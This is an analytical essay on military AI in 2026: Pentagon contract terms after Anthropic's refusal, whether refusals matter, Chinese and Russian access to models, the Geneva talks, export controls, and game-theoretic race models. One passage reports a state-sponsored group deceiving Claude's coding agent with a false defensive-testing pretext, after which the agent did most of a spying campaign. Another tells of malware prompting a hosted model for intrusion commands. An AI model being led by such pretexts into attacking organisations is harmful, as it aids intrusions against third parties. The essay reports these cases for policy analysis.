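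This goes beyond the law, which lets agencies buy such data and analyse it. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, called it an improvement if the government acts in good faith. In comments that thezvi quotes, he then imagined how a government lawyer with bad intentions would get round it. "Surveillance" has a technical meaning in American intelligence law, roughly the interception of communications, so the lawyer could argue that analysing purchased data is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest continuing activity, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York might be neither. The word "intentionally" also lets officials say that they were looking for foreigners and swept up Americans by accident.

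According to thezvi, Anthropic offered late in its talks with the Pentagon to allow some work under foreign intelligence law, provided that Claude did not have to analyse large amounts of third-party and public data on Americans. The Pentagon was willing to compromise on other wording but insisted on that analysis. A few days later, it accepted a clause from OpenAI that appears to forbid much of it. If both accounts are right, either the Pentagon changed its mind or it reads OpenAI's clause more narrowly than most people would.

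### Google, xAI and the common terms

Much less is known about what Google and xAI agreed to. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that both had accepted use in any lawful scenario before the break with Anthropic. xAI won approval for classified work the week of the break. The papers Biddle obtained contain no "System Oversight" section for either company, but the government had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

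The original contracts of July 2025 gave all four developers a similar advisory role. The companies would forecast the risks of upcoming models, run simulated crises with Pentagon staff and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google would also hold seminars on responsible AI. In this role, a supplier can warn the Pentagon against uses it thinks are dangerous, but it has no power to stop them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects even to the advisory role, because a company that assesses the risks of its own product has a conflict of interest.

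### When the customer breaks the terms

OpenAI says that if the government violates the contract, "we could terminate it". Critics object that termination is the supplier's only real remedy, and a poor one. To use it, a supplier has to find out about the violation and be willing to lose the business. If it has a 20 percent chance of finding out and would end the contract in half of those cases, an official who breaks the terms faces only a 10 percent risk of losing the model.

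Ending the contract may not stop the Pentagon from using a model either, since copies it has installed, like those of Claude, would keep running. OpenAI could in principle cut off a model that runs in its own cloud, but the president's June memorandum requires contracts to bar suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval. Soldiers might also be relying on the model when it is cut off.

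A supplier's threat to leave is stronger when the customer has no substitute. Until February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model running on the Pentagon's classified networks, so Anthropic could have put real pressure on the Pentagon by threatening to leave. The Pentagon now uses several models, so the same threat from any one supplier would be weaker.

A contract could give the supplier options between protesting and leaving. An independent auditor with a security clearance could review a sample of uses each month. The contract could also require the Pentagon to report violations to Congress, or let the supplier suspend one kind of use while the rest continued. OpenAI's published clauses include none of these, though its redacted oversight section might.

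### Who took the work after Google and Anthropic

Many people in the industry doubt that a refusal achieves anything. The replacement argument is that if one developer refuses, another will supply the same thing.

Google's departure from Project Maven in 2018 is the standard example. Palantir took over the work, which grew into the Maven Smart System. Google's refusal kept the company out of weapons work for about seven years, until it dropped its pledge against such work in 2025, but the military still used AI in targeting.

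Replacing Claude was harder because other companies had built it into their systems. The Pentagon had about six months to do it. On 17 March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products being used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

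Accounts conflict on when the Pentagon finished removing Claude. Michael told Vincent and other reporters on 10 September that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago". But the Taiwanese journalist 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, relates a BBC report in which several sources said that staff were still using Claude in early October for work that included operations against Iran. The sources may have meant systems other than Maven. Pentagon officials confirmed in the same report that they had now stopped using Anthropic's products. A former defence official told the BBC that such models are not "plug and play" and that removing one is painful.

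The Pentagon thus found successors, but it needed about seven months to install them, with three willing companies and the president's backing.

### What a refusal changes

The replacement argument is about consequences, but some reasons for refusing have little to do with them. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George could still be right to decline, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. An engineer who refuses to help spy on her neighbours can give the same reason, even if someone else might do the work.

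A developer that refuses to supply a model in order to prevent harm needs to know what its refusal changes. Suppose the armed forces want a model for a surveillance programme that, without safeguards, would wrongly target 100 people over two years. The developer's safeguards would protect 40 of them, and a rival's would protect 20. If the developer refuses, there is a 90 percent chance that the rival supplies a model instead and a 10 percent chance that nobody does.

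| The developer's choice | Calculation | People wrongly targeted, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Supply with its safeguards | 100 − 40 | 60 |
| Refuse | 0.9 × (100 − 20) | 72 |
| Supply without safeguards | 100 | 100 |

A developer that can keep its safeguards does more good by staying. Refusing would lead to 12 more victims, because the rival's weaker protection outweighs the small chance that the programme never starts. Refusal becomes the better choice if the developer's safeguards would protect fewer than about 18 people and the rival's would protect half as many.

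The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its two contractual bans, so the first row of the table was not available. For Claude Gov, there was little else to prevent mass surveillance, so Anthropic's choice was closer to the one between 72 and 100. Even if the rival had no safeguards, refusing would reduce the expected number from 100 to 90. OpenAI, by contrast, believes it can accept the clause and still protect people through its software. Whether it was right to sign depends largely on how well that software works, which outsiders can't check.

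These figures leave out the good a model does. If nobody replaces it, which has a 10 percent chance of happening, patrols would also go without its warnings of an ambush. If the lawful and harmless uses matter a great deal, a developer has more reason to stay and object to the harmful ones.

### Delay and other companies' terms

Refusal looks better if the replacement is delayed. If the rival needs seven months to install its model, the programme runs for only 17 of the 24 months, and the expected number of victims falls from 72 to 51. That is lower than the 60 in the first row, so refusing would be better even for a developer that could keep its safeguards, although useful work would also stop for those seven months.

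The Pentagon went on using Claude during the 2026 changeover, so it had no gap in access to a frontier model. Anthropic's refusal may still have delayed the move to looser terms. While the old contract remained in force, the frontier model in daily use on classified networks was subject to Anthropic's two bans, and systems under looser terms took over only as they became ready.

A refusal can also influence what other companies agree to. If Anthropic's example led the rival in the table to strengthen its safeguards and protect 30 people instead of 20, the expected number of victims would fall from 72 to 63. If seeing Anthropic punished led the rival to protect only 10, the number would rise from 72 to 81.

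There are signs of both effects. On the morning of 27 February, hours before OpenAI signed, Altman said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits. OpenAI then put versions of them in its contract, asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, and within days obtained stronger wording on surveillance. It might have done none of this if Anthropic had quietly accepted the clause in January. However, Altman has admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed", and OpenAI's published wording on weapons did not get stronger.

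Within days of the ban, ten start-ups had stopped using Claude for defence work and were looking for replacements, their investor said in Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Google's and xAI's acceptance of the clause is weaker evidence of intimidation, because both had agreed to it before the Pentagon punished anyone.

### What employees can change

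Staff protests are one way that one company's refusal can affect another's terms. A developer depends on a small number of researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, so their objections can harm it more than a customer's would. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested before the company decided to leave Project Maven, and the decision is hard to explain without the protest.

The protests of 2026 had less visible results. In late February hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. The signatories argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies, which would work only if each feared that the others would give in. OpenAI signed its agreement anyway, and Google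 joined the classified networks in May. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the agreement, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation.

OpenAI's new surveillance clause came a few days after the letter, but lawyers, journalists and users were also criticising the company then, so nobody outside it can say how much the employees contributed. The letter also had far less support at Google than the 2018 protest, even though the company had grown a great deal since then. A few hundred signatures and one prominent resignation may be enough to get a clause rewritten, but they did not stop either company from supplying its models.

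## What China, Russia and US allies obtain from their AI firms

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and went on selling Claude to other customers. The race argument holds that rivals will use AI without limits, so keeping limits means losing. Its supporters often say that no Chinese company could do what Anthropic did. In an article for the think tank CEPA, Elly Rostoum writes that American companies may resist defence work or set conditions on it, while Chinese ones are unlikely to do so "and in law, unable to". Generous and colleagues also see "a tight integration" between Chinese AI companies and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

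Claims about what China obtains from its AI firms can refer to what Chinese law allows the state to demand, what the government hopes to get, or what the PLA actually receives. The evidence is different for each.

### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military technology development. It grew out of a policy from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods, partly to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has since made it central to his defence policy. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, explain that its two main military aims are to let the PLA draw on civilian technology and to have civilian companies compete for defence contracts that state-owned firms used to dominate. The reforms have had mixed results.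 Officials now use the term less often in public, although their goals seem unchanged.

The government also uses subsidies and tax incentives to encourage civilian technology firms to adapt their products for military use, according to The Decoder. A state that could easily order every company to hand over its best work would have less reason to offer these incentives.

### What Chinese law can demand

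Western officials most often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Anyone who obstructs their work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases.

The law is about intelligence work, so an agency could plausibly use it to demand a company's data about foreign users or help analysing intercepted messages. It is a less obvious basis for ordering a company to build targeting software for the army.

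China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 requires citizens and organisations to prepare for mobilisation in peacetime and to carry out assigned tasks once the state has ordered it (Article 5). They must also accept the lawful requisition of civilian resources (Article 55), which could presumably include a developer's data centres. Most of these powers depend on a formal decision to mobilise, and China has not made one over AI.

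On paper, the difference from the United States is smaller than Rostoum suggests, because the Defense Production Act also lets the president order companies to accept defence contracts. The larger difference is that US companies can fight the government in court. Anthropic sued and won in one court. A Chinese developer has no realistic prospect of beating the security services in court, and officials in a one-party state can put pressure on its managers without citing any law. Rostoum is probably right that an open refusal like Anthropic's would be very hard in China, but that doesn't show how often the PLA makes such demands or how much it gets.

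### What the PLA buys

To study what the PLA bought, McFaul and his colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 public notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. "AI-related" is a broad category that includes language and vision models, drones, simulators, logistics systems and robots.

At least 3,789 organisations bid for these contracts and 1,560 won one. The researchers studied the 338 that won two or more:

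- **State-owned companies** won the biggest contracts, worth about $747,000 on average. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars and drone-swarm software, won 90, the most of any state-owned company.
- **Research institutions** won 423 contracts. Nearly half went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and seven universities with close ties to the defence industry.
- **Nontraditional vendors**, meaning companies that do not report any state ownership, won 764. They made up almost three quarters of the 338 organisations, but their average contract was worth only about $170,000.

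iFlytek Digital, the most successful nontraditional vendor, won contracts for a speech-processing and translation system and for decision-support software. Harbin Engineering University was hired to develop a model for reassigning tasks within a swarm of underwater drones. A state-owned institute in Nanjing got $5.1 million for a system to gather and use large amounts of data.

These records support part of what Generous and colleagues say. Civilian companies and universities supply the PLA, and many seem eager to. But the companies were competing for contracts, and the top three nontraditional vendors, iFlytek Digital, PIESAT and JOUAV, specialise in speech, satellite imagery and drones. This looks more like an ordinary defence market than an army commandeering its country's best general-purpose models.

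The sums were also modest. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totalled $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. The Pentagon's agreements with four frontier developers in July 2025 were worth up to $800 million in total. The comparison is rough because the American figure is a ceiling and the Chinese one leaves out classified contracts, which may be much larger. McFaul and colleagues warn that their data are not representative of everything the PLA buys. The public market was growing, though. The PLA published 1,249 notices between May and December 2024, about 20 percent more than in the same months of 2023.

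In an earlier study, CSET examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. Command systems and automated targeting software were the least common purchases, and most of those appeared designed to help people make decisions. CSET found no sign of a focus on lethal autonomous weapons or automated nuclear launch. This is useful evidence that China was not racing to remove people from decisions, but the contracts are six years old, and a military would probably keep such projects secret.

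The PLA wants some AI systems that would trouble a developer with Anthropic's views on surveillance. The Decoder describes procurement documents for systems that would identify the political opinions of foreign populations, predict unrest and manipulate what adversaries believe. Many of the documents set short deadlines so that the PLA can try out ideas cheaply without waiting for a breakthrough.

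### DeepSeek and other open models

The larger CSET dataset ends in December 2024, a month before the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, the open-weight model that made it famous. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. By then, the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support missions by itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. Like Sankar's figure for the Maven Smart System, this speed claim comes from people with an interest in the product. Neither example shows that the PLA has used DeepSeek in combat or that the results were good.

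DeepSeek's licence for V3, the model it released just before R1, forbade all military use. R1 came with a standard open licence that has no such ban. It isn't known why the company changed its terms. The old ban would have been almost impossible to enforce on an open-weight model.

American developers have had the same problem. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted an old version of Meta's Llama into a tool for military intelligence, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude in 2025 to spy on about 30 organisations. The group persuaded Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive security tests, and the agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the hackers had to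 check the results because the model sometimes made things up.

China's People's Liberation Army can get capable AI models without compelling anyone to supply them. It can download them, and for some purposes its hackers can try to use deceptive prompts to get help from a foreign developer's product.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The best recent comparison concerns cyber attacks. In July 2026 the British and American government testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski give the results:

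| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws exploited well enough to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the table implies. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

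Kimi K3 took over a network once, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview took over a similar one in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely, because a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time has about a 15 percent chance of succeeding no more than once in ten. Chinese models therefore seem to have trailed by at least a few months on this task, and by more on its hardest part, which is turning a software flaw into full control of a machine.

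The lag matters less for other military work. A six-month-old model may serve a translator or a logistics planner nearly as well as the newest one, especially if the army can adapt it freely and run it on its own computers.

### What China says about human control

China has publicly accepted some limits on military AI. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, however, China had declined to endorse a broader blueprint for military AI at a summit in Seoul, which the United States supported. Neither country signed the declaration at the next summit, held in Spain in February 2026.

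US-China relations over AI improved later that year. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to open a line of communication about AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

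Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*. This wording leaves a good deal open, since a drone strike in a small skirmish might not count as a major action even if the drone picked its own target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. There is also no published way to check whether either side is keeping to it.

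Russia is harder to classify. It maintains Perimeter, a Soviet-era system built to pass on launch orders if an attack has killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker would still make the final decision. Perimeter is much older than frontier models, but it shows that a nuclear power may hand part of a launch decision to an automated system if it fears losing the ability to retaliate.

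### The Geneva talks of November 2026

That same week, governments were meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Early in the week of the UN talks on AI weapons, a clear majority of states supported a proposal to agree a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening all the important parts of the text were in square brackets, which mark disagreement between states. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions. By half past three it said only that they would "elaborate"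 one, and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold's employer campaigns for a treaty, but the main facts match other reports. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said the governments had given themselves until 2028 and had not committed to binding rules.

The positions of the three largest military powers do not fit the picture of a restrained America facing rivals who reject every limit:

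- **Russia** led the opposition. Diplomats accused its delegation of filibustering, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).
- **The United States** looked for a text that everyone could accept, but was reluctant to be bound. It largely prefers to let each state set its own controls under existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).
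- **China** expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to have one, as did Iran and many European states.

China may have given up little by offering its support, since its diplomats could expect Russia to block a treaty whatever they said. In earlier talks, China also proposed banning only weapons that meet a demanding list of conditions, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can learn to go beyond what its makers intended. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the ban would not cover a drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch.

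Allied governments were divided too. In October, fifty states, including France and Germany, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. But the Guardian later reported that both countries resisted a binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. They may have changed position during the week, or the reports may describe different parts of the text. Britain did not join the October statement and also favoured a voluntary agreement.

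### What is known about Russia

Most public evidence about Russia's military use of AI models comes from its opponents and the companies whose products it has misused. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft said that a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence had used OpenAI's models to research satellite communications and radar. OpenAI closed the group's accounts.

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that sent written instructions to a version of Qwen hosted online. The model replied with commands for searching the victim's computer and collecting documents. The Ukrainians attributed the software, with moderate confidence, to the same Russian group, which no longer needed an account with an American developer.

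Russia depends on other countries for hardware as well. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that used AI to find targets by itself. It had a small Chinese computer with an American Nvidia processor. The drone's software is not a frontier model, but if the Ukrainian account is right, Russia has already used roughly the kind of weapon that Anthropic's ban concerns.

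Russia's state-controlled bank Sberbank trains its own language model, GigaChat, while the technology company Yandex used the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model, as the starting point for one of its main models in 2025. There is little public evidence about how Russia's armed forces use either. Because Russia relies on Chinese models, its access to language models depends partly on what Chinese developers choose to release, though nobody can take back a model it has already downloaded.

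### How European armed forces buy AI

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, the leading French AI developer. The agreement gives all the armed services access to Mistral's models, which run on French-controlled infrastructure. The ministry's AI agency oversees the work. French law allows the state to requisition goods and services for defence, but a contract was enough because Mistral wanted the business.

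Helsing, a German company, was founded in 2021 specifically for defence work. It sells strike drones and software for combat aircraft, and has supplied drones to Ukraine. It says it works for democracies and that a human stays involved in all critical decisions when its drones are used. It has also worked with Mistral on AI models for defence since 2025. Its example suggests that a democracy with too few willing suppliers can sometimes get a new one, because investors will fund a start-up whose staff have chosen military work.

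Britain relies more on American companies. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google for secure cloud computing and AI, and announced a partnership with Palantir that could lead to work worth up to £750 million over five years. The AI Security Institute's tests give British officials unusually good knowledge of what frontier models can do, but no control over Britain's continued access to them.

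None of these governments had to force a developer to sell, which shows that a democracy can equip its armed forces with AI without first establishing that every developer has a duty to help. Voluntary contracts still might not be enough in a major war, and Mistral's models are less capable than the best American ones.

### The export order of June 2026

US allies can easily lose access to American models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. The company could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening, Fortune (2026) reported.

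Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that the Commerce Department cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined group of countries, then applied its order to nearly every foreigner, including those in allied countries such as France.

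On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. It ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and foreign customers got Fable back the next day with tighter safeguards. The episode lasted less than three weeks, but Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries had lost access without warning or contractual remedy. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

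The order also meant that in June 2026 Anthropic could not lawfully supply these models to Britain or France without a licence, even if it had a duty to help defend just institutions there. A developer can therefore help defend democracies in general only as far as its own government permits, and that government may withdraw all permission within an afternoon.

Allied governments can protect themselves by running models on their own machines, as France can with Mistral's. For countries without a developer of their own, the most capable model they can download may be Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could stop releasing future ones. Copies an ally had already downloaded would keep working, but they would gradually fall behind whatever the PLA was using.

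## Whether competition rewards lifting safety limits

Whatever its diplomats said in Geneva, China may drop limits on military AI that the United States keeps. The race argument treats this as a good enough reason for the United States to drop them too. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Rivals will use AI in war without comparable limits.
2. A country that keeps a limit will be weaker against those rivals than it would be without it.
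3. The lost strength could cost the country a war or force it to give in to threats.
4. That would be worse than the harm the limit prevents.
5. Therefore the country should lift the limit.

China's and Russia's conduct only partly supports the first premise. People who make the argument often assume the second, although limits differ greatly in how much they reduce military strength. A ban on domestic surveillance is unlikely to weaken an army as much as requiring a person to approve every shot.

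Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong that disputes the comparison, sums up the usual reasoning as "if we don't build it, then they will". Whether AI competition works this way depends on what each side could gain and lose, and several researchers have tried to analyse this mathematically.

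### A game about cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their game has four parts:

- Capability is a team's skill at building AI. It falls at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher the maximum, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.
- Safety is a level from 0 to 1 that each team chooses. It is also the winner's chance of avoiding disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of causing one.
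- Enmity, also from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds someone else's success. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and another team's success is worth 1 minus the enmity.
- The winner is the team with the highest score after subtracting safety from capability.

For example, a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.4 scores 0.3. A rival with a capability of 0.5 can beat that score only by cutting its safety level below 0.2.

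Armstrong and his colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

### How much safety a leader can afford

With two teams that know each other's capability, the result takes only a few lines to derive. Call the leader's advantage in capability D, its safety level s and the enmity e. To win, the rival must cut its own safety below s − D. Winning is then worth just under s − D to the rival, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival therefore has no reason to overtake if:

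s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the most safety the leader can keep is the smaller of 1 and D/e, the formula Armstrong and colleagues give for the top team. The table applies it to a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Value to the rival of overtaking | Value to the rival of letting the leader win | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% |
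| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |

If the leader in the first row raised its safety to 0.5, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth nearly 0.3 to the rival, compared with 0.25 for letting the leader win, so the rival would overtake.

The leader wins in both rows. With high enmity, it cuts safety only to stop the rival from overtaking, which raises the chance of disaster for everyone. A larger lead would let it keep more safety. If American models are ahead of Chinese ones, as tests in July 2026 suggested, the game implies that the United States can keep more safety limits than China can. But nobody can measure D or e for the two countries, so the formula shows only the direction of each factor's effect.

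The team that is behind may also have reasons to be careful. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races between states, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is not very capable or if its rival is only moderately hostile.

### More rivals, more enmity and more information

The same game gives an average chance of disaster when nobody can choose the size of the lead. The figures below come from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, with maximum capability set to 1.

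| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a team is tempted to take risks when it happens to have low capability, and the winner of a large field is less likely to be such a team. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model and also finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

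Information affects risk less consistently. The risk is never higher when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, than when they know more, but learning about rivals can raise or lower it. In the table, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 are safer if they know each other's capability than if each knows only its own. If the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1, knowing each other's capability instead raises the risk from 33 to 42 percent, because teams that discover they are close in capability race harder.

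*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the team with the higher score is likely but not certain to win. It finds that knowing rivals' capabilities makes a race safer unless very small leads decide it. In the limiting case without luck, its formula for the leader's safety is again the smaller of 1 and D/e.

One historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with its own 40.

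A false belief about a rival can start a real race. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of China racing for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), and that American talk of such a race could help bring it about. Such talk is weak support for the first premise of the race argument unless someone has checked what the rival is doing.

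### What the game leaves out

In the Armstrong game, safety always costs speed, at a fixed rate of one for one. This is reasonable for a developer that delays a new model to test it. It fits a limit on use much less well, because a ban on spying on Americans does not slow the training of the next model. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, list what a country needs to build national power in AI, including chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff. Anthropic's two limits use up none of these. (Clancy and Naugle measure what a country can build and run, not what it allows people to do with it, so their list cannot show that limits on use cost nothing in a war.)

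The game also ends when one team wins the only prize, whereas armed forces use AI every day, can copy each other and can recover from a bad year. A disaster in the game harms everyone equally, but many military mistakes harm mostly civilians in one place. The teams also cannot negotiate, inspect each other or punish cheating.

Treating safety and speed as separate may make racing look safer than it is. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that researchers use current AI systems to make later ones safer. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of AI is available for that work for half as long. A race would then reduce safety even if no developer cut its safety budget.

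### When disaster costs more than winning is worth

In the Armstrong game, a disaster wipes out the value of winning but does no further harm. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a catastrophe can harm a state more than winning would benefit it. Two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses gives up some speed, but is safe if it wins. Each state weighs the harm of a catastrophe against the benefit of a safe win.

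Two examples calculated with the formulas assume that the loser gets nothing and that there is little uncertainty about the technology. If the states are level, each will match the other's pause as long as a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the other state is racing, pausing is worthwhile only if a catastrophe would be at least about 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

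If one state has enough of a lead to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, the leader does better to pause even though its rival will race. Pausing lowers its chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent, but the lower risk of catastrophe more than makes up for that. This contradicts the idea that a country must always drop its safety limits when a rival does.

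Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. The results also depend on the 15 percent figure and on states having only two options. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. According to the paper, a catastrophe that hurts both sides doesn't affect either side's decision, so each acts only on the fear that the other will get there first. That argument is persuasive if the catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins. If a careful winner is less likely to cause it, as Roussel and colleagues assume, the danger gives each side a reason to be careful.

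*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable.

### Trust, secrecy and sabotage

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence, the expectation that it could overpower any other country's military, is also a reason not to race. Losing control of a technology that powerful would be disastrous. It would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, and give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. They therefore think that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the others show it too.

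In one illustration with invented numbers, two states each get 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks the other will show restraint with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from restraint and 1 + p from racing, so restraint is better when p is greater than 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth less, a state would need more confidence in the other's restraint for restraint to be the better choice.

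They concede that a state may race despite the danger if it distrusts its rival. Suppose a state sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that a rival will build superintelligence if it holds back. If the state thinks a rival's success would be as bad as losing control, it will build. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that conditions for the United States and China to cooperate could arise when the analysis includes growing risks of misuse and loss of control.

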